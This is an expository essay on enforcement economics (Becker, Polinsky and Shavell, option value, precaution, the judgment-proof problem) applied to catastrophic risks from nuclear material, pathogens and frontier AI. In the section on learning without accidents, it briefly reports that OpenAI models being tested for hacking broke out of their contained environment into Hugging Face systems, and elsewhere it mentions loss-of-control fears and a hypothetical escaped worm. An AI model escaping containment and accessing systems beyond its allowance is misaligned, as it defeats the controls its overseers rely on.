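# Regulatory enforcement when a single violation could be irreversible

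## How does ordinary enforcement work, and why does it tolerate some violations?

Regulatory enforcement is how public authorities make people and firms follow rules. It includes licensing, inspection, investigation, prosecution and the collection of fines, and it applies to activities as different as parking and running nuclear reactors. In most fields, authorities do not expect full compliance. They accept that some drivers will speed and some factories will pollute, so they catch some violators and rely on the threat of penalties to limit the number of violations. Economists have a well-developed theory of why this is sensible. It is much less clear what authorities should do when a single violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe, as some people fear could happen with nuclear material, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. These cases differ from the ordinary theory in a few identifiable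 ways, so this section explains the theory first.

### The expected penalty

Economic writing about punishment goes back to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, the subject received little attention until the late 1960s, according to a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (1998), *Public Enforcement of Law*. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, revived it, and a very large literature has followed.

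Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people who break rules make choices the same way everyone else does, but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. A person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of the same time and resources, after allowing for the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

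If a factory can save 100,000 euros by dumping its waste in a river instead of paying for disposal, and inspectors catch one dumping in ten, a fine of 500,000 euros still leaves dumping profitable. The expected penalty is one tenth of the fine, or 50,000 euros, so the factory comes out 50,000 euros ahead on average. The expected penalty equals the saving when the fine is one million euros, so the factory does better by obeying only if the fine is higher than that. In general, if g is the gain, p the chance of detection and f the fine, the factory obeys when p × f is greater than g, so the fine has to exceed g/p.

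This arithmetic assumes that the factory's owners are risk neutral, meaning that they treat a one-in-ten chance of losing a million as equivalent to a certain loss of 100,000. Becker's model also allows for other attitudes to risk, which affect whether certainty of punishment deters more than severity, as traditional courtroom wisdom holds. In his model, a 10 percent rise in the chance of conviction deters more than a 10 percent rise in the penalty only if offenders prefer risk. He cited two studies of seven serious crimes in American states that found the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

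It takes a fine of one million euros to stop this factory from dumping, but on the standard view, whether it should be stopped depends on the harm. For a risk-neutral offender and a fixed chance of detection, Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by that chance, so $1,000 of harm with a 25 percent chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. The factory's chance of being caught is 10 percent. If its dumping does 300,000 euros of damage to the river, the fine should be three million euros, and the factory will stop. If the damage is only 60,000 euros, the fine should be 600,000 euros, which works as a price that the factory will sometimes pay as it goes on dumping. By this accounting, society is 40,000 euros better off each time the factory dumps, because dumping saves it 100,000 euros.

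Becker's Chicago colleague George Stigler (1974) questioned that accounting in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. He doubted that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell answer that most of their conclusions hold even if such gains do not count. More acts would then qualify as undesirable, and the best penalties and the best level of enforcement would both be higher.

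### Why the best number of violations is not zero

Becker put his main question in a form he admitted was strange: "how many offenses should be permitted". He added up society's losses from offences: the damage they do minus what offenders gain, the expense of catching and convicting people, and the burden of punishment. A fine adds almost nothing to the total because the money only changes hands, but prison adds a lot because it needs buildings and guards and takes years out of people's lives. The best policy makes the total as small as possible. If detection and punishment were free, and every offence did more harm than good, the best number of offences would be zero. Because inspectors have to be paid, the best number is above zero.

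Suppose the river has many factories, each dumping does 300,000 euros of harm, and a team of inspectors costs one million euros a year. The first team catches the obvious cases and deters most of the rest, so later teams have less to do.

| Inspection teams | Dumpings per year | Harm (million euros) | Cost of inspection (million euros) | Total (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
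| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The third team costs a million euros and prevents two dumpings, which together would do 600,000 euros of harm. A regulator who wants the smallest total of harm and enforcement costs therefore hires two teams and accepts four dumpings a year. Nobody approves of those four, but preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. Subtracting the factories' savings from the harm, as Becker would, changes the totals, but two teams is still the best choice.

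Regulators can raise fines instead of adding inspectors, which costs almost nothing, but this works only up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection has the same expected value as a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance, and the second needs far fewer inspectors. Taken to its limit, this argument favours the largest possible fine and very little detection. However, a fine cannot take more than the offender has. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Courts also make mistakes, and an enormous fine that sometimes lands on an innocent firm is a serious harm in itself. Stigler added that if the penalty is equally severe for every crime, offenders have no reason to stop at a small one: a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

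Polinsky and Shavell show that even when the fine is at its maximum, the best probability of detection leaves some people undeterred. Suppose enforcement were strict enough that the expected fine exactly equalled the harm. The people it only just deterred would be those whose gain from offending was about as large as the harm they would do. If the authority relaxed enforcement slightly, these people would offend, but their gains would nearly offset the harm. The authority should therefore relax enforcement slightly, because the money it saved would outweigh the small net loss to society.

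The case for tolerating some violations does not depend only on the offender's gain, because it can also hold for conduct that has no merit. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, considered acts that society would like to deter entirely, such as tax evasion, and found that the benefit of deterring everyone often will not cover the cost.

In Becker's model, though, more harmful offences should carry both a higher chance of conviction and a higher penalty, and fewer of them should remain. He checked this against American figures for 1960, in which murderers served more than nine years on average before release and car thieves less than two, and the chance of conviction also rose with the gravity of the crime. This is weak evidence, because Becker warned that the conviction figures contained large errors, and legislators who never considered costs might well have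 produced the same pattern. Stigler wrote that enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but that a society will come near that level of spending only for crimes of enormous importance. The ordinary theory therefore allows near-total enforcement, provided that the harm is large enough and that someone can say how large it is.

### Before the act, during it, and after the harm

Fines for detected violations are only one way to control dangerous conduct. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal methods by whether they take effect before an act, after the act but before any harm, or after the harm. The approaches relevant here can be sorted the same way.

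Preventive rules, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, apply before an activity starts. They include bans, licences and required reviews. For example, a factory might need an official to approve its waste plan before it can open. Shavell's examples include refusing permission to operate a nuclear power plant and fencing a reservoir so that nobody can get in to pollute it.

Continuous monitoring means checking an activity repeatedly or constantly while it runs, to catch a breach in time to stop it. A sensor in the factory's outflow pipe would do this. Monitoring belongs in the middle of Shavell's line, where an authority can act on a violation that has not yet hurt anyone, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers before any fire has broken out.

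Liability, or ex post control, is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. After the fish die, the people downstream sue and the factory pays. Liability can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), therefore describes liability as partly preventive and partly responsive.

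Prevention requires an official who can tell in advance which activities are dangerous. Where the people doing the work know far more about the risk than the state does, Shavell argues, waiting for harm has an advantage, because the harm is itself evidence of the danger. Lawsuits are expensive, but liability can still cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs and most careless acts injure nobody. He guesses that a system that tried to judge every dangerous act, harmful or not, would have at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law has now. Constant monitoring would also be too expensive. His example is a police officer in every car, which would prevent a good deal of bad driving but cost far too much. Safety regulators save money by checking at random and by checking things that rarely change. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a hotel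 has sprinklers, but can't easily track how much firewood the owner keeps in the basement from week to week, so regulators mostly don't try to control it.

A firm can break a rule without causing harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The law can penalise the firm for using the tank, with an expected penalty of $1 million to match the average harm, or it can wait for a rupture and charge the full $10 million. In principle both approaches deter equally well, but in practice a firm may be able to pay $1 million and not $10 million. Economists call a party that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes judgment-proof.

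Harm can also occur without a violation. A careful driver sometimes hits a pedestrian, and a tank that meets every standard sometimes leaks, because past a certain point extra precautions cost more than the accidents they would prevent. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares the two rules that legal systems apply to such cases. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, while under the more common negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the courts demand. Accidents would therefore still happen if everyone complied, and a regulator who sees no accidents cannot conclude that everyone is complying.

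### What the model takes for granted

The theory works well for rivers and speed limits partly because somebody can put a price on the harm. The formula for the fine and the table of inspection teams both need that number, and without it there is no point at which hiring another inspector stops being worthwhile. Becker acknowledged that he was assuming people agree on how much damage an offence does, and he saw "obvious merit" in the objection that no sum of money makes up for a murder.

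Fines also work only if violators can pay them. A fine of a million euros deters a firm with only 50,000 euros no more than a fine of 50,000 would.

Ordinary enforcement also relies on repetition. Becker's model deals with numbers of offences, and its best policy strikes a balance over many of them. Four dumpings a year is an acceptable result because the river survives each one. Repetition also helps authorities learn. Becker expected errors in measuring harm to shrink with experience. Stigler compared setting penalties to statistical inference, in which officials estimate a person's tendency to offend from a sample of past behaviour, and estimate it more accurately the longer they watch. Without that sample, officials can only guess at the chance of detection, the size of the harm and the response to a fine.

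The model's last assumption, unstated because it is so ordinary, is that after the violation there will still be a court to hear the case, an official to collect the fine, and an offender they can reach.

For three activities, at least one of these assumptions is in doubt. A single diversion of nuclear material could lead to a weapon against which, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, there is no defence, and neither the thief nor any government could compensate for the damage. An engineered pathogen can keep spreading after it leaves the laboratory, so the harm has no obvious upper limit and is hard to price, and regulators cannot count on learning from a series of small releases. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds or the damage. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of such systems,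 leaving nobody able to impose a penalty.

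## What changes when one violation could be irreversible?

For enforcement, a harm is irreversible if no later payment, repair or correction can undo it, at any price society could meet. In a looser sense, every loss is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Murder is irreversible even in the narrower sense, and legal systems deal with it by punishing the murderer afterwards, so irreversibility alone does not defeat the ordinary theory of enforcement. The theory has problems when the harm is also very large, because it relies on solvent offenders, working courts and a long record of past cases, all of which a large enough harm can remove.

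### When a later penalty stops deterring

The threat of a penalty can prevent harm even if the penalty would come only afterward, because people consider it before they act. Liability for catastrophes is therefore weak for some reason other than its timing.

One weakness of fines is that an offender can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company can save 100 million euros by skipping a safety test, but doing so adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost 10 trillion euros. The expected harm is 1 billion euros, ten times the saving, so the company should run the test. But if its assets are worth 50 billion euros, no court can take more than that. Its expected payment is then only 5 million euros, so it gains 95 million euros on average by skipping the test. A larger fine would not change this, because the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full penalty.

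The size of a disaster also affects the chance of collecting a penalty. In Becker's model, worse offences should carry a higher chance of conviction. Past some point the chance falls instead, because the catastrophe kills the offender or destroys the courts. The company's owners would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they have no financial reason to weigh everyone else's losses. In a 2024 law review article, Noam Kolt likewise argues that organisations building AI systems have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harm spread across society.

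Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes. If the company's engineers sincerely think the chance of disaster is one in a billion, they will put the expected payment at 50 euros. The regulator can still deter them by fining the company for the missing test, since an inspector can find that a test is missing whatever anyone thinks about the risk of disaster. A terrorist who steals a pathogen in order to release it is harder to deter, because he counts the harm as a gain. He may accept any punishment, so somebody has to stop him physically.

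The ordinary theory also needs a price for the harm. In principle, it can handle a very high one. If the harm is priced at 10 trillion euros in the table of inspection teams, the best number of teams rises. The theory is harder to apply when people cannot agree on any price. Sunstein describes some losses, such as the extinction of a species, as qualitatively distinct from losses of money, though this does not make them infinitely valuable. He also observes that people put prices on the *risk* of irreversible losses. A government that cannot say what a destroyed city is worth may still be able to decide how much to spend to cut the chance of losing one from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

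### How small chances add up

A river can survive a few dumpings a year, but where a single breach could cause a catastrophe, the regulator needs to know the chance that even one will occur.

Suppose that each opportunity for a breach, such as one laboratory handling a dangerous pathogen for one year, has the same chance p of leading to a breach, and that the opportunities are independent. The chance that one opportunity passes without a breach is 1 − p, so the chance that all n opportunities do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

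| Chance of a breach at each opportunity | 100 opportunities | 1,000 opportunities | 10,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A compliance rate of 99.9 percent, which most regulators would be very pleased with, leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one violation over 1,000 opportunities. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity were one in a million, the chance of at least one over the same 1,000 opportunities would be about 0.1 percent.

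While the total risk is small, it is roughly n × p, so doubling the number of laboratories adds as much risk as doubling the error rate in each. If a regulator halves the error rate while the number of laboratories quadruples, the risk roughly doubles. The regulator must therefore control the total number of opportunities for a violation as well as the average rate. Each further year also adds opportunities, so any fixed rate above zero makes a violation almost certain if the activity goes on for long enough. To prevent this, the rate has to keep falling.

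The formula gives the chance of a breach, but many breaches do no harm. If one breach in a hundred leads to catastrophe, a breach rate of 0.1 percent per opportunity means a catastrophe rate of one in 100,000, or a risk of about 1 percent over 1,000 opportunities.

Real opportunities are also rarely independent. Suppose every laboratory buys the same air filter, and there is an even chance that its design is faulty. Each laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of a breach if the design is faulty and no chance if it is sound. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 opportunities is now 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if the opportunities were independent, because all the breaches occur in the case where the design is faulty. A shared cause also helps the regulator, since testing one filter gives information about all of them.

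### The value of waiting

Controlling the number of opportunities means refusing or postponing some of them. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) concluded that expecting to learn more is an extra reason to postpone an irreversible step, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher studied the decision to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

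In a two-period example, an activity would bring in 10 billion euros in the first period. In the second, there is a 90 percent chance that it proves safe and brings in another 50 billion, and a 10 percent chance that it proves dangerous and does 300 billion of harm. Once the activity has started, nobody can stop it. If the regulator waits, research during the first period will reveal whether the activity is safe.

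| Choice (billion euros) | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start now | 10 | 50 | −300 | 25 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then start | 0 | 50 | −300 | 15 |
| Wait, learn, start only if safe | 0 | 50 | 0 | 45 |

If the regulator compares only "now" with "never", starting now looks right, since 25 is more than 0. It still looks right if the regulator replaces the uncertain second period with its average of 15, because waiting then only gives up the first 10 billion. Henry proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads to irreversible decisions too often. Once the regulator takes account of the research, waiting is worth 45, which is 30 more than waiting without it. Arrow and Fisher called this difference the quasi-option value, the extra value that the prospect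 of learning gives to keeping a choice open.

In this example, waiting is still worth 30 even if the research detects the danger only half the time. Waiting is better than starting now as long as the research would detect the danger more than a third of the time. Below that, the lost income outweighs the protection.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. If the only way to find out whether an activity is dangerous is to do it, the regulator learns nothing by waiting and is in the third row of the table. Some knowledge about pathogens and AI systems can only be gained this way. But a developer can often learn from a weaker model or a smaller experiment first, and then a step-by-step approach has much of the value of waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports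 that uncertainty and irreversibility favour caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that this effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

"Waiting" here means postponing the dangerous activity. In climate policy, however, Sunstein notes that "wait and learn" has meant postponing regulation while emissions continue, which can allow irreversible harm. People who worry about irreversibility there prefer to regulate first and learn afterwards.

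### Learning without accidents

Regulators ordinarily learn from repeated violations, but they have no past cases to study when a catastrophe has never happened. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives runaway AI and climate tipping points as examples of unprecedented events, and pandemics from novel viruses as events too rare for anyone to estimate their odds reliably. He warns that omitting such possibilities because nobody can quantify them could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis.

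A clean record is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an industry has carried out 1,000 dangerous operations without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 0.3 percent per operation, a record that clean would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring, so the record doesn't rule out that risk at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that risk, the next 1,000 operations would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. To show from its record, by the same standard, that the risk is below one in a million per operation, the industry would need about three million operations without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill everyone who keeps records, every surviving record will be clean regardless of the risk.

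Regulators therefore have to learn from smaller events. It helps to distinguish final breaches from precursor breaches. A final breach is the violation that causes the irreversible harm, such as releasing an engineered pathogen in a city. A precursor breach is an earlier, still correctable violation that makes the final breach possible or more likely, such as leaving the pathogen in an unlocked freezer or falsifying the inventory so that nobody notices a missing vial.

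Most assumptions of the ordinary theory hold for precursor breaches, such as leaving a freezer unlocked. The violator is still solvent, the courts are still open, and the breaches may be frequent enough for a regulator to estimate how common they are and whether fines reduce them. Polinsky and Shavell's substandard chemical tank is a small-scale example, because the law can penalise the owner before the tank ruptures. For final breaches, regulators may use the same tools too late or never.

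Some AI incidents have already proved correctable. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models when they broke out of their contained environment and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to European regulators. People could study the event and fix what had gone wrong, whether or not any company had broken a rule.

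It is often clear only in hindsight whether a breach was a precursor or the violation that caused irreversible harm. For example, an unlocked freezer is a precursor if somebody locks it in time. A regulator also cannot assume that there will be warning signs before every catastrophe, because some paths to disaster may be short, and a violator who intends the harm will try to hide the earlier steps.

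Catastrophe can also happen when nobody breaks a rule. Shavell's careful driver sometimes hits a pedestrian, and a laboratory that follows every procedure may still have an accident that the procedures do not cover. Kolt describes a further possibility with AI, that the worst risks may come from many technical and social systems interacting rather than from any single product. One of his examples is a drug-discovery tool that somebody repurposes to design chemical weapons. The tool's developer may have complied with every existing rule.

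Enforcement makes operators follow the rules, so it cannot reduce a danger that the rules allow. If 1,000 fully compliant operations each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, perfect enforcement leaves a total risk of about 1 percent. Reducing that risk requires better rules, fewer operations or safer technology.

### The case for precaution and Sunstein's objections to it

International agreements called for extra caution about irreversible harm long before advanced AI. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a mild form of the precautionary principle. The strongest form prohibits any activity that might endanger the public until whoever wants to carry it out proves it safe.

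Sunstein has spent years trying to separate the sound parts of this principle from the unsound ones. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two narrower principles. Under the first, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing a harm later if it is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unclear, which applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to law. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case if an outcome could be catastrophic.

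He objects to going much further because precautions bring costs and dangers of their own. Strict rules on genetically modified crops, for example, might remove a cheap source of food for people in extreme poverty. A government that had to prohibit everything that might lead to disaster would therefore have to prohibit some of its own prohibitions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly describes regulation as a bundle of reduced risks and countervailing harms.

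The same dispute appears in decision theory over the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he gives the example of a technology that would bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year at best and lose 10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban, which is absurd if society can easily afford to lose 10 million. He also imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as other serious dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left to deal with the other threats.

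Maximin is more attractive when nobody can assign probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, offers a choice between an option that will either pay you $100 or get you shot and one that will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner concludes that maximin makes sense when three conditions hold together: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the choosers care little about what they give up by being cautious.

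Frontier AI is a hard case because of the last condition. Society loses almost nothing by refusing to permit an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous and has little medical use, so the argument for refusal is strong. Stopping the development of advanced AI could mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth. Sunstein therefore suggests roughly comparing, without probabilities, how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much society loses by avoiding it. He gives no general formula for the hardest cases, but he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

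### Do tiny probabilities justify any restriction?

If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it, even one in a trillion, outweighs any finite benefit. Almost any activity could conceivably lead to extinction, so this reasoning would justify banning a new vaccine or a chemistry course. Because it supports every restriction, it doesn't help a regulator choose among them.

Gardiner replies that regulators should count only credible threats, not outcomes that are merely imaginable. They would then need evidence of a mechanism that could cause the harm, which they have for a stolen nuclear weapon but not for the chemistry course. The test is vague in borderline cases, and Sunstein points out that two standard examples of applying it, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

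Experts give substantial probabilities to AI catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see each other's answers and revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, if governments and companies continued as they were. Their average estimate was 21.5 percent for the risk from AI systems with capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. Even with practical safeguards in place, they put the chance above 5 percent for all 24 risks.

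These figures are averages of personal judgement, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, from which a rich country could recover, so the survey does not measure the chance of irreversible harm. A forecasting tournament they cite comes closer, estimating a roughly 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI this century. That estimate is also a judgement, but if it is even roughly right, the case for precaution does not need to assume infinite losses, because a 3 percent chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 240 million.

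Rough numbers can be enough for a decision. Sunstein notes that if a cybersecurity rule costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without knowing the exact figure. This reasoning works only if someone can put limits on the range of benefits.

### Blocking an activity can also be irreversible

A ban can itself cause irreversible harm, for example if it delays a cure and people die of the disease. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because air pollution from other fuels killed people whom cheaper nuclear energy would have saved. They add that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If so, either allowing or restricting it could lead to catastrophe, and treating one of those catastrophes as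 infinitely bad does not settle which to choose. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, similarly notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as can the harm it prevents.

The option argument already counts some of this loss. In the two-period example, waiting is the better choice even though it gives up 10 billion euros for good. If the first-period benefit were 40 billion, starting at once would be better. The losses also differ in kind, because society can end a delay and collect most of the later benefits but cannot restart a civilisation after extinction. This reply depends on society being able to end the delay, since a temporary ban that nobody can repeal also destroys an option. Winter and Bullock observe that regulation tends to be hard to change once it is in place.

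A ban must also reduce the danger. If one country stops and others carry on, it loses the benefits, but opportunities for a breach may hardly fall worldwide. For this reason, Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe. Their objection weakens the case for unilateral bans more than the case for international ones, though they see no realistic prospect of a treaty soon.

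In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that restricting what AI companies may release limits people's freedom before anyone has shown that the harm will occur. They add that the burden falls on toolmakers and ordinary users instead of the criminals who misuse the tools. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for it when less restrictive measures exist. They would invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. When computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, software makers and security researchers responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to the internet.

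The worms are an example of harm that society could survive and learn from, but society cannot recover from irreversible harm. Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's other proposals would still help because they could prevent the harm. For instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker from obtaining a pathogen, whether or not AI helped to design it, and it acts at a point where it restricts fewer people.

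Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now and to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and giving agencies flexible powers. This is an option in Sunstein's sense, and taxpayers pay for most of it. They argue that such institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Their plan depends on some warning arriving before the irreversible violation, and on officials having the authority and time to act on it.

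## Can liability deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for?

A government that does not yet have an AI agency can still rely on its courts. American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to hurt others. That duty covers AI developers too, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In one of their examples, a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. The victims could sue the company for carelessness even if no legislature had written a rule about containment.

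Liability also makes use of what the company knows. A regulator who writes safety rules has to work out which precautions are worth taking. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to work this out itself, and it understands its own systems better than any official does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent new precautions. He argues that rules can make companies adopt established safety practices, but that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet.

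Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. They still think society should rely mainly on regulation, partly because a company that causes a catastrophe probably couldn't pay the damages.

### How much care does a judgment-proof company take?

The standard model of this problem comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. An accident does harm H, which exceeds the company's assets A. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)H. A strictly liable company can lose only its assets, so it minimises x + p(x)A.

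Suppose the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x/10), where x is the company's spending on care in millions of dollars. If the company spends nothing, the risk is 1 in 100, and every 23 million dollars spent on care divides the risk by ten. An accident would do 1 trillion dollars of harm, and the company has 50 billion.

Each extra million dollars spent on care removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, so it pays for itself as long as the expected loss is above 10 million dollars. Society would lose a trillion dollars, so its expected loss falls to 10 million when the risk is 1 in 100,000, which takes 69 million dollars of care. The company would lose only 50 billion, so it stops spending at 39 million, when the risk is still 1 in 5,000.

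| | Spending on care | Risk of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $69 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $79 million |
| Company with $50 billion | $39 million | 1 in 5,000 | $200 million | $239 million |
| Company with $1 billion or less | nothing | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The company with 50 billion dollars saves 30 million on care and adds 190 million to the expected harm. It runs 20 times the risk it should, which equals the ratio of H to A. The two match exactly only for this shape of curve. If risk fell roughly in inverse proportion to spending, the company would run about 4.5 times the right risk. A company with a billion dollars or less takes no care, because the first million dollars of precautions would save it less than a million in expected liability.

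Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a larger harm does not change the company's behaviour. It spends 39 million dollars whether an accident would cost 50 billion, 1 trillion or 16 trillion. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the last figure, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States, as a yardstick for an AI catastrophe. At 16 trillion, the company would run 320 times as much risk as it should.

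The company will also take on projects it should leave alone. With proper care, the project in the example costs society 79 million dollars on average, so it should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. The company's own costs are 49 million: 39 million for care and 10 million in expected liability. It will therefore go ahead with a project worth 60 million, even though the average cost to society is 239 million.

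A company with a high market value might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Its shares could be worth very little after it caused one, so victims could collect much less than the company was worth before.

### Why a negligence rule can hold up better

Under a negligence rule that requires $69 million of care, a company that spends that much owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Under strict liability, spending more only lowers the chance of having to pay. The negligence rule therefore gives a company a stronger reason to meet the standard, and Shavell shows that it can lead companies to take proper care even when their assets are smaller than the harm.

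Obeying the standard of care would cost the company 69 million dollars. If a company with assets of 400 billion were negligent, it would spend 60 million on care and expect to pay another 10 million in damages, for a total of 70 million. It therefore obeys, and the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. Under strict liability, the same company would spend only 60 million on care, leaving a risk of 1 in 40,000.

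For the company with 50 billion dollars, negligence costs only 49 million dollars in total, so it ignores the standard. In this example, the negligence rule works only if the company's assets are at least H/e, or about 368 billion dollars.

The rule also requires the court to know that 69 million dollars is the right amount. Courts often judge reasonable care by industry practice, so if every developer spends 39 million, a court may accept that amount. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's work on liability, plaintiffs would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and under current law they could not argue that the company should not have built the system. A company that takes reasonable care also does not pay for the harm it still causes, so a negligence rule does little to deter projects that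 are too dangerous even with proper care.

### When is regulation better than liability?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the company would be unable to pay for the harm, who knows more about the risk, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when companies understand the danger better than officials do. AI developers know how they trained their models and what happened in their own tests, but they may still not know how large the risk is. Before it sold shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can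 give that warning without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100,000. Developers' informational advantage over regulators may therefore be small for rare catastrophes.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. OpenAI reportedly has insurance of up to 300 million dollars for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That would cover 0.03 percent of the trillion-dollar harm in the example. A developer can also use its own money, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a copyright case, but that amount is only 0.15 percent of a trillion dollars.

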